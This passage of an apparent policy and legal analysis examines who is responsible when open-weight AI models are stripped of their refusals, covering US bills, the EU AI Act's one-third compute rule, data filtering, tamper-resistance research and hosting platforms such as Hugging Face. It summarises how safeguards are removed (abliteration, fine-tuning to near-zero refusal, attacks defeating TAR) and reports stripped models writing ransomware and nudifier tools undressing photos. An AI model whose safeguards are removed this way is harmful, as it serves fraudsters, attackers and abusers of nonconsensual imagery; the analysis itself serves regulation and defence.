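The July text may also have the odd effect of requiring more reports from developers with stricter licences. A developer must report any "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning of it, and the definition includes unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights. Read literally, this would require a developer that forbids the removal of safeguards, as Meta does, to report each stripped copy it learned about, but not a developer using Apache 2.0, which authorizes such changes. The California law avoids this problem because it counts unauthorized modification only if it results in death or injury.

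A developer that breaks the reporting rules can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The money would go to the government, not to victims.

#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Prior approval matters most for open-weight models, because the regulator could not reverse a mistaken approval. Hashim and colleagues do not mention a separate rule for altered copies. If every altered copy needed its own approval, most modifiers could not afford to comply. If none did, the regulator would have to assume when judging the original model that people will remove its safeguards. Free-speech law may also limit such licensing.

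#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors released a discussion draft by December 2, according to the Targeted News Service. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

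The published accounts of the draft do not support critics' claim that it makes developers liable for versions that other people later fine-tune. Hashim and colleagues describe liability for unintended actions that developers' models take against third parties, and the sponsors' November announcement does not mention open weights or altered copies. A rule about unintended actions seems meant for agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, such as one that breaks into another company's systems during a test. A model stripped of its safeguards that writes a scam for a fraudster is doing what its user intended. If a fine-tuned agent attacked someone without being instructed to, the original developer's liability would depend on whether the draft still treats the altered copy as the developer's own model.

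Trahan has also proposed a liability law, the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm.

H.R. 8094, a less prominent bill that went to a House committee in March, would divide duties more clearly. A company that builds on someone else's model could link to the original developer's disclosures, but would have to make its own once it significantly changed or retrained the model, according to LegisLetter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). However, the bill exempts fully open-source models, so the requirement might not apply to some models with their safeguards removed.

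### Testing a stripped copy

OpenAI's simulated attack on gpt-oss was roughly what a testing duty would require. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. OpenAI then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. These versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" danger threshold. The biology version may have been slightly more capable than the best open-weight models of the time.

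OpenAI's test was much better than measuring how often the original model refuses, because it assumed that the refusals would be gone. One such test can also replace thousands of smaller ones. If a developer has shown that its model is acceptably safe without refusals, a hobbyist who only removes them has created no danger that the test missed. But the result depends on the testers' methods and the tools available in August 2025, and someone may later connect the same model to better software. OpenAI also both ran the test and set the threshold.

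Other developers may do much less. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when to release weights, and noted that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They propose matching how openly a model is released to the safety its developer has demonstrated.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge from training data

A developer can also make removing safeguards less dangerous by keeping hazardous material out of the training data, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with text related to biological threats removed from some of the training data. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through fine-tuning for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of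 biothreat text, more than ten times what earlier defenses had withstood. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training and did not noticeably harm other abilities.

In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford obtained a stronger effect by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. The filtered model was small, with under 2 billion parameters, but the effect grew with model size.

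In the first study, a filtered model could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt. This is the main weakness of filtering, because a stripped model with a search tool might recover much of what the filter removed. Filtering is also less suited to crimes that rely on ordinary skills. A developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data, but a model that can write a polite bank notice can also write a fraudulent one, and much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at programming.

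### Making refusals harder to remove

Work on safeguards that resist removal has gone less well. Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues trained small Llama and Qwen models to explain their refusals at length, which seems to spread the refusal across more of the model's internal activity (*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, 2025). After abliteration, refusal rates fell by at most 10% in the defended models and by 70–80% in ordinary ones. But the defense targets only abliteration, and a modifier can choose a different method.

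An earlier method, TAR, trained models against simulated tampering, and its safeguards reportedly survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues then showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that small changes to the attack could defeat TAR, and warned that such defenses are easy to overestimate. *TamperBench* (2026) has since tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, and a form of fine-tuning was usually the most damaging.

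A law requiring safeguards that nobody could remove would therefore effectively ban open weights. Requiring developers to use cheap, proven defenses would be more reasonable. At present, that means filtering information about biological threats out of training data more than making refusals harder to remove.

### A workable duty for developers

A duty on the original developer would work best if it applied to models with dangerous capabilities, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. Computing power is easier to measure, but gpt-oss shows how much a threshold of 10^26 operations can miss. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would make this problem worse over time, because it lets the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it, even if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. A regulator could instead require developers to run a short test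 on any model above a low computing threshold, and a full test on a copy with its safeguards removed only if the first result was worrying.

A testing duty also seems better than strict liability for most releases. A developer can estimate its cost in advance, and a court can still hold a careless developer liable. But a victim may get nothing if the developer tested properly and failed to foresee the harm. For catastrophic harm, which no hobbyist could pay for, a compensation fund or compulsory insurance with a cap would cover some of these losses without exposing developers to unlimited claims. None of this would help the nurse, since most of these proposals concern disasters with dozens of deaths or hundreds of millions of dollars in damage.

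Developers would also need a defense for when someone else substantially modifies their model, but removing refusals should not be enough to trigger it. Otherwise a developer could release a model with dangerous knowledge, protect it with refusals that take ten minutes to remove, and blame the first person who removed them. The defense makes more sense when a modifier adds a capability that the developer left out, for example by training a filtered model on virology papers. If the developer had tested a copy with the refusals removed and found it acceptably safe, responsibility for the new danger should pass to the modifier.

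## The European Union's rule: duties only after a large modification

The European Union already has a rule for when responsibility passes from a model's developer to someone who modifies it. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the main duties fall on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops it and places it on the market under their own name. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, generally treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so hardly anyone who publishes a model modified this way has a provider's duties.

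### What a provider must do

The Act's model rules cover "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about that many operations, so most of the models people strip of safeguards probably qualify.

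The provider of such a model has to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build products with the model. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law, publish a summary of the training content and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. None of these duties concerns what the model refuses to do.

Safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as large-scale risk, for example to public health or security, that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate others. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took no more than about 7.5 × 10^24 operations to train, so it is probably below the threshold. However, the Commission also counts computing used to generate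 private training data, which that figure may leave out.

Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025. Its safety chapter calls for safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a European Commission report from October 2026, covers another part of the Code. It deals with how a provider should divide responsibility for risk among its own staff and managers, not how to divide it between a developer and a modifier.

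### The open-source exemption

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence escape some of the paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk.

| Duty | Ordinary release | Free and open-source release | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
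| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission, risk testing and reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission also rules out some indirect ways of making money, such as offering the model only on a site that shows advertisements, or collecting personal data from users for anything except security, but it allows optional paid support. The guidelines do not mention donations.

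Apache 2.0 and the MIT licence meet these conditions. Meta's Llama licences probably do not, because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, and the Commission lists such user limits as disqualifying.

It is less clear whether a developer can forbid the removal of safeguards and keep the exemption. The Commission accepts proportionate, "safety-oriented terms" that restrict the use of a model in dangerous applications, but it also says that anyone must be able to modify the model without restrictions. A developer that bans using the model for hacking might therefore keep the exemption, while one that bans removing safeguards might lose it. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Commission has not defined which terms are acceptable. Developers of smaller models thus have a reason to avoid a clause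 like Meta's. Developers of models with systemic risk cannot get the exemption anyway, so they would lose nothing by adding such a clause.

### The one-third rule

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, they become the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant for "the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". An "indicative criterion" is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

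If a modifier does not know how much computing the original developer used and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other model.

Suppose a hobbyist wants to strip a model that has 70 billion parameters and whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The same formula fits an example from the guidelines that PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 operations. For the hobbyist's model, the figures are:

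- **Original training:** 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations
- **Threshold:** one third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24
- **Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens:** 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10^18

The threshold is 500,000 times the compute used in the hobbyist's fine-tuning. A single Nvidia H100 chip running at full speed could finish the fine-tuning in about 70 minutes but would need 67 years to reach the threshold. Even the lowest fallback figure is about 8,000 times the hobbyist's total. Editing the weights directly may involve no further training, so it could use almost no compute.

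The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out, and the rule in effect compares amounts of training text. This hobbyist would have to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly because it treats people who modify small and large models alike.

Merging a stripped model with another model could put the result above the systemic-risk line, even though the merge itself takes almost no computing. When the Commission assesses whether a model has systemic risk, it counts the computing used to produce all the weights that went into it. If both counted in full, merging two versions of the 70-billion-parameter model would give 1.26 × 10^25 operations, which is above the line. A sensible regulator would count the two versions' shared training only once.

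A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, including any new training data. The original provider may still have duties too, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier also takes on the safety duties.

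The Commission's first draft was stricter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the April 2025 version set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 operations for modifying an ordinary model, still hundreds of times more than the hobbyist used. It would also have made a modifier responsible for systemic risk if the original training and the modification together exceeded 10^25 operations. The final version of the section on modifiers has no such rule. A company could take a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and modify it with another 2 × 10^24 without meeting the one-third criterion, even though the total exceeds 10^25.

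The rule stayed the same through 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended many parts of the AI Act in July but did not change the articles on the classification and duties of general-purpose models. The Commission also does not appear to have revised its guidelines by early December.

### Whether removing refusals could count anyway

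The guidelines leave some room for a different reading, because the one-third criterion is only indicative and the Commission promises to assess each case individually. Removing refusals leaves a model's generality and capabilities roughly unchanged, but it can make a dangerous model much more likely to help someone build a weapon. A regulator could plausibly call this a significant change in systemic risk, however little computing it took.

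This argument works only if the original model already has systemic risk. The Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities. Removing safeguards adds no capabilities, so it does not give a weaker model systemic risk. The 70-billion-parameter model is below the 10^25 threshold, but the number of models above it is growing. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

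Even for the most capable models, the Commission's reasoning mostly weighs against treating the removal of safeguards as a large modification. A provider cannot avoid the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards "still poses systemic risks". If safeguards do not affect the legal category, removing them does not obviously change anything, though one could still argue that it makes an existing risk worse. The Commission also says that a modifier should take over the safety duties after a large modification because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how the risk would change. That reason fits safeguard removal poorly, since any developer that publishes weights can foresee that someone will remove the refusals.

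The Commission's other statements suggest that it did not mean to cover models with their safeguards removed. In April 2025, its AI Office assumed that no third-party modification yet changed systemic risk significantly, although people had been sharing uncensored models for about two years. A later Commission question-and-answer page states the rule more firmly than the guidelines do, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute.

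The EU's Court of Justice has the final word and could reject the Commission's interpretation. A hobbyist who removed the safeguards from a very capable model would then have to test it for catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft, even after publishing them for anyone to download. But the Commission has said it will base enforcement on its interpretation, so this is unlikely to happen soon.

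A modifier might also become a provider by putting their name on the model. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a company that brands someone else's general-purpose model should take on a provider's duties, as the Act already provides for high-risk products. Orrick sees a similar exception in the product guidance that the Commission cites. Huihui-ai might be covered because it puts its account name in its models' titles. However, the Commission says a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant. Hacker and Holweg also accept that an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" would avoid provider status based on branding, and a modifier could switch to one in seconds.

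### A threshold based on computing or on risk

The Commission chose computing power as its criterion partly because people can estimate it fairly easily, while measuring a change in risk takes expertise that most modifiers lack. A very large modification also probably uses a lot of new data, which makes the duties on copyright and training content relevant. And the Commission wants companies to be able to adapt models without "excessive regulatory burden". A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses do not develop general-purpose models of their own. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the criterion now, and describes it as "primarily forward-looking".

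Hacker, a legal scholar, and Holweg, a professor of operations management, object that small changes can have large effects, citing evidence that even light fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in unexpected ways. In one example, an organization fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech from the website 4chan. If the organization does not become a provider, nobody has to assess the resulting chatbot, because the original developer did not do the fine-tuning and the Act does not class such a chatbot as high-risk. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research center, also warns that computing power may soon become a poor measure of risk as fine-tuning and small specialized models improve.

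Hacker and Holweg were responding to the April draft, but their objection applies to the final rule too. They would keep the computing threshold and add a "consequence scan", a short, structured check of what might go wrong. If the scan revealed a major new risk, the modifier would become a provider even after a tiny modification. Many models with their safeguards removed would fail the scan, because a substantial increase in biological or nuclear risk would be enough to fail it. Someone who adapted a model for customer service would usually pass.

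This is a better test of danger than computing power, but it depends on modifiers, many of them hobbyists, to run the scan honestly. Its effect would also be limited, because a modifier who became the provider of a model without systemic risk would have to complete paperwork but not safety testing. If the stripped model were free and open source, only the copyright policy and the training summary would be required, and someone who edited the weights directly might have no training data to summarize. The modifier could meet every duty and still publish a model that refuses nothing. The EU would have to change the duties as well as the test to make a difference for most stripped models.

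Hacker and Holweg also want the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive to use the same test, so that a new provider is always a new manufacturer. If courts used the Commission's threshold to decide who is a manufacturer, modifiers could escape liability as well, but the Commission's guidelines apply only to the AI Act.

### What stays with the original developer

The guidelines do not specify who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible for compliance, even though someone else made the change. The Act does not require modifiers to tell the developer what they did. Orrick advises developers to put reporting duties and audit rights in their licences. These terms make sense for business customers but would not work for anonymous downloaders, and the developer could lose its open-source exemption by including them.

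If a model has systemic risk, its developer must still assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life. The Commission's explanation of the threshold implies that the developer should anticipate modifications below it, and the removal of refusals is one of the easiest to anticipate. This expectation and the Code's reference to fine-tuning attacks together come close to requiring the developer to test a copy with its safeguards removed before release, as OpenAI did.

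If the 70-billion-parameter model is below the systemic-risk threshold, a developer that releases it under Apache 2.0 must have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data, while the hobbyist who removes its safeguards has no duties. The Act's rules for models don't require either of them to consider what the modified copy might do.

Developers that put a model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. OpenAI's gpt-oss does not qualify for this grace period because OpenAI released it three days too late. The grace period apparently does not cover people who modify older models. Clifford Chance (2025) concludes that someone who significantly changes an older model has had duties for that change since August 2025.

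### Products built on stripped models

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished products people use. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. An application developer who builds a stripped model into a commercial chatbot is therefore the provider of that system, however little computing it took to strip the model. The developer has to make sure that the chatbot lets people know they are dealing with an AI and that the text it generates carries a machine-readable mark.

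Heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A company that used the stripped model in such a system would need to manage the system's risks and document how it works. The Omnibus postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products.

The Omnibus also added a ban on marketing AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). It also covers a system with a different purpose if the system can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. The law's introduction lists refusal training and content filters among possible safeguards. An app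 built on an image model with its safeguards removed, and with no filters of its own, could easily be illegal even if its maker advertised it only for lawful adult images.

The developer of the original image model has some protection, because the ban covers only output that people can get "without requiring significant technical modification". The developer could argue that stripping the safeguards is such a modification, but a court might disagree if a free program can do it in minutes. In April 2026, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) asked legislators not to hold open-source providers liable for other people's misuse if the providers had taken reasonable precautions. The final text partly grants this request. Developers must respond when they learn that people are getting around their safeguards, but only with measures that are reasonable given how they released the system, and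 the text gives "open-source releases" as an example.

The ban will not affect most stripped models, because it mainly concerns images, video and audio, and most of the well-known stripped models generate text. It also applies to systems and not to weights alone, so it covers a developer who turns a file of weights into an app but may not cover the modifier who uploaded only the file.

### Enforcement against anonymous and foreign uploaders

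The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and order its provider to reduce risks or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Draft rules could give it more time to act, because six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

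The Commission can use these powers only against providers. It therefore cannot fine someone under the model rules if their modification was too small to make them a provider, even if it knows who they are.

A pseudonymous modifier outside the EU who crossed the threshold could still be covered, because the Act applies to providers anywhere in the world if they place a model on the EU market, and the Commission regards uploading it to a public repository as one way of doing so. But the upload has to be part of a commercial activity, so a volunteer who earns nothing from it may not be covered. The Commission could normally contact a foreign provider through its EU representative, but the open-source exemption removes the need for one unless the model has systemic risk. A €15 million fine would have little effect on someone with no assets in Europe, and withdrawing the model would not remove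 existing copies.

This situation is unlikely because a large modification is expensive. At $2 an hour per chip, reaching the threshold for the 70-billion-parameter model would cost well over $1 million. Anyone who can spend that much is probably a company that regulators can find, and nearly all the modifiers who are hard to find are far below the threshold.

Regulators can enforce the rules more easily against applications, since a business that sells one is usually identifiable and has customers. But national authorities supervise most applications, and many countries have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight of the EU's 27 members had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, according to the Chinese business reporter 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. When an anonymous account shares a free model with its safeguards removed, the most practical target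 is the site that stores the file, which has separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act.

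## The case for making hosting platforms responsible

Many of the people who remove safeguards from models use pseudonyms, but well-known companies run the sites that distribute the modified models. Hugging Face, the largest site, has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. A fraud victim who cannot identify the person who modified a model could easily find Hugging Face, whose staff can delete a file or close an account in minutes.

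*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that developers are responsible for creating harmful models, while distribution platforms are "principally responsible for their accessibility". A host makes a stripped model easy to find and download, even if someone else removed the safeguards. It can easily stop doing so once its staff know what the file is, and uploaders often label these models "uncensored" in the title.

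The main danger of making hosts responsible is that they would delete too many models. Hugging Face gains almost nothing from any one of its 3 million models. If a single model could expose it to a large legal claim, it would have good reason to delete that model at the first complaint, even if security testers depended on it. A fair rule therefore has to give hosts a workable way to tell harmful models from useful ones.

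### What the hosts forbid

Hugging Face's rule on hacking depends mainly on the content's purpose. ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, part of an archive of companies' terms, records a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". The rule also covers content that attempts to generate malicious code. A general chatbot without refusals would probably be allowed, since it writes malware only if a user asks. The site hosts thousands of models with "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, which suggests that Hugging Face reads the rule the same way.

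Another clause depends on what a model could do. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must try to reduce the chance of anyone using their files to produce pro-terror material or material that sexually exploits children. Removing a model's refusals increases that chance, so many people who modify models would break this clause if Hugging Face applied it literally. However, ConductAtlas' index describes it as a rule for Australian users. The clause probably exists because Australia's online safety standards cover sites that distribute AI models.

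GitHub also considers purpose, and forbids AI projects that are designed for, or encourage, the creation of sexual material involving minors, sexual images of people without their consent, or violent extremist propaganda. Its moderators consider how a project is configured, marketed and documented, and which sites it links to. They can therefore act against a project whose instructions contradict its disclaimer.

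GitHub is more lenient toward hacking tools. It allows "dual-use" code, meaning code that helps both attackers and defenders, and assumes that the people who post it mean well. If criminals abuse such code very widely, GitHub usually requires a login to see it, and removes it only as a last resort. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) explains that GitHub takes this approach because security researchers study attack code to detect malware and build defenses.

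In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. The ban depends on what a model depicts, so an uploader cannot avoid it by claiming a harmless purpose.

Ollama's registry lists models with "abliterated" in their names, so in practice Ollama does not exclude models for lacking refusals.

| Host | Main rule or practice | What the test depends on | Labels and access controls |
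|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Bans content designed for hacking, and sexual content without consent | Mostly purpose | Uploaders can make users accept conditions; a tag marks violent or sexual material |
| GitHub | Bans projects that promote abuse images or extremist propaganda; allows dual-use security code | Purpose, judged from the whole project | GitHub can require a login |
| Civitai | Bans models of real people | What the model depicts | A notice on some requests for a real person's likeness |
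| Ollama | Lists stripped models openly | No test for missing refusals in practice | Uploaders' own names and descriptions |

Neither of these labels shows users whether a model still refuses anything. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes the site's "Not For All Audiences" tag as a way to spare people violent and sexual content they did not ask for. According to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), Civitai's notice permits only "worksafe" images of the person and explains how that person can ask for the request to be removed.

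Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face does not appear to have changed the site's policy. ConductAtlas last captured the policy on October 21, seven weeks after the announcement, and had recorded no change to the version dated April 10, 2025. Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer, and he mentioned improving safety and model evaluation but no new content rules. Nvidia also organized the July letter that favored protections tied to demonstrated harms, so it seems unlikely to want a broad ban. But Nvidia is a much richer target for lawsuits than Hugging Face was alone, which may make its lawyers more cautious.

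### The GLM-5.3 takedown

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a copy of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that had been stripped of its safeguards. In September, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had judged GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques defeated its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they also acknowledged that the model could help defenders. Stokel-Walker reports that in their tests the model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, in a separate set of tests, complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed.

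The copy came from an account called Audnai, which marketed it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". When Stokel-Walker looked at the site after the removal, several similar models were still there:

- Audnai's other abliterated version of GLM-5.3, which by the account's own tests refused just 7.5% of harmful requests
- Audnai's "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1
- a GLM-5.3 version from an account called dealignai, whose makers described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers in tests
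- models from other accounts, including huihui-ai, with names that advertised them for offensive security work

Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed one model and left the others. The deleted model's title stated a purpose that the policy appears to forbid, but dealignai's description was at least as explicit, so the title alone may not explain the removal. Hugging Face may have received a complaint about only the deleted model, or its staff may have disagreed about where security testing ends and attack begins.

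If the model was deleted because of its title, Audnai could have kept it online by renaming it, which is a serious weakness in a test based on purpose. The deleted model and Audnai's surviving GLM-5.3 model may differ in ways that matter, but Audnai advertised the lack of refusals in both names, and someone who wanted the deleted one would probably settle for the other.

Users had to accept conditions to download the surviving version. On Hugging Face, this kind of gate gives the uploader each downloader's username and email address, a record that could help the police identify a user. But the uploader is the person who modified the model, who has little reason to check whether the details are real and can set the gate to approve everyone automatically. Hugging Face could run the gate itself for stripped versions of the models that are best at hacking, and ask for proof of identity.

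Hugging Face has its own reasons not to ban models that will discuss attacks. When its staff investigated the July break-in, they first tried leading commercial models, but these did not work for the job. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide on Hugging Face's site, Boudier (2026) therefore advises security teams to have their own open model ready. Gating such models would meet that need better than deleting them, because a company's security team can prove who it is.

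### Tools that make fake nude images

Besides storing files, Hugging Face offers "Spaces", small applications that people use through a web browser and that run on computers Hugging Face provides. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, tested the nine most popular image-editing Spaces with a photo of a woman and a plain six-word request to make her topless. Seven complied, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. Only 3% of the tools the group audited had any moderation. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

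The case for holding the host responsible is much stronger for image-editing Spaces than for downloadable text models. Hugging Face could require every such Space to use a filter, and could switch off any that did not. Most users of a Space never receive the weights, so switching it off ends their access unless they find another service.

The problem is also mainly enforcement, since Hugging Face already has a relevant rule. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* makes consent central to how the site treats people's identities. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* nevertheless found dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. *Hugging Face*, a page by the Australian regulator eSafety, includes both the company's statement that it removes such models and reports that users keep uploading them.

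After the AI Forensics study, France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and the police service for reporting illegal online content, Pharos (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai, a large hosting platform, attributed its ban on content depicting real people partly to new AI regulations in the United States and Europe and partly to pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Civitai needed card companies to collect its revenue, which gave them influence that no victim had.

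Users began organizing on the chat service Discord in early May 2025 to save copies of the models, when Civitai indicated that changes were coming, and stepped up their efforts after it announced the ban. Civitai had promised the original uploaders a short period before it removed the models, which also gave other users time to copy them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face.

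An earlier tightening of Civitai's rules had a similar result. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied 23,947 image models that uploaders advertised for uses that major hosts prohibit or restrict. Civitai introduced the new rules on April 23, 2025, and the next day a large number of these models appeared on CivArchive, a site with no content policy. CivArchive keeps descriptions of models and links to files on other sites, not the files themselves, so those sites could still break the links by deleting the files.

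Some of the demand may also have moved to the anonymous forum 4chan. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise there in mentions of tools for making fake intimate images in July and August 2025. The study treats this as possible displacement from Civitai, but the two-month gap between the ban and the rise makes it weak evidence that the ban was the cause. None of these studies measured whether people made fewer fake images after the ban, which is what mattered to the people depicted.

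### Notice and action under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, an EU law from 2022, protects a host from liability for illegal content that users upload if the host does not know about it. Once the host knows, it keeps the protection only if it acts quickly to remove the content or block access to it. Every host must give people an easy way to report illegal content. A report counts as knowledge if a careful host could tell from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal. Governments may not require hosts to monitor everything they store.

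The Act leaves it to other European and national laws to define what is illegal. Suppose Hugging Face receives two reports. The first is a complaint that a language model is "uncensored". No general EU law forbids removing a model's refusals, so this report doesn't oblige Hugging Face to delete the file. The second is about a Space that undresses people in photographs and has no safeguards. The AI Act's December ban covers such systems, so Hugging Face would probably have to act on this one.

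That ban had little visible effect on its first day. Mantzarlis reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) that nine of the ten most-visited "nudifier" websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. At least two sent photos to a model they labeled as Qwen. A public host could delete every Qwen model adapted for this purpose without affecting a website that already runs its own copy. Authorities would have to act against the website or the companies that keep it online. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on Cloudflare and Google, among others.

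The Digital Services Act also requires hosts to enforce their own terms diligently and objectively, and to explain a removal to the affected user. Larger platforms must send these explanations to a public EU database. An uploader in Europe who lost a model as Audnai did would be entitled to reasons, even though Hugging Face gave a journalist none. The company would struggle to call its enforcement objective if it left near-identical models online, unless it could point to a relevant difference.

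Platforms must suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal content. This rule would help against an account that specialized in abuse images, but it does not cover accounts that compress language models with their safeguards removed, because those models are mostly legal. The strictest duties, which include assessing risks to society as a whole, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, so it appears to be below that threshold, although the law also counts visitors without an account.

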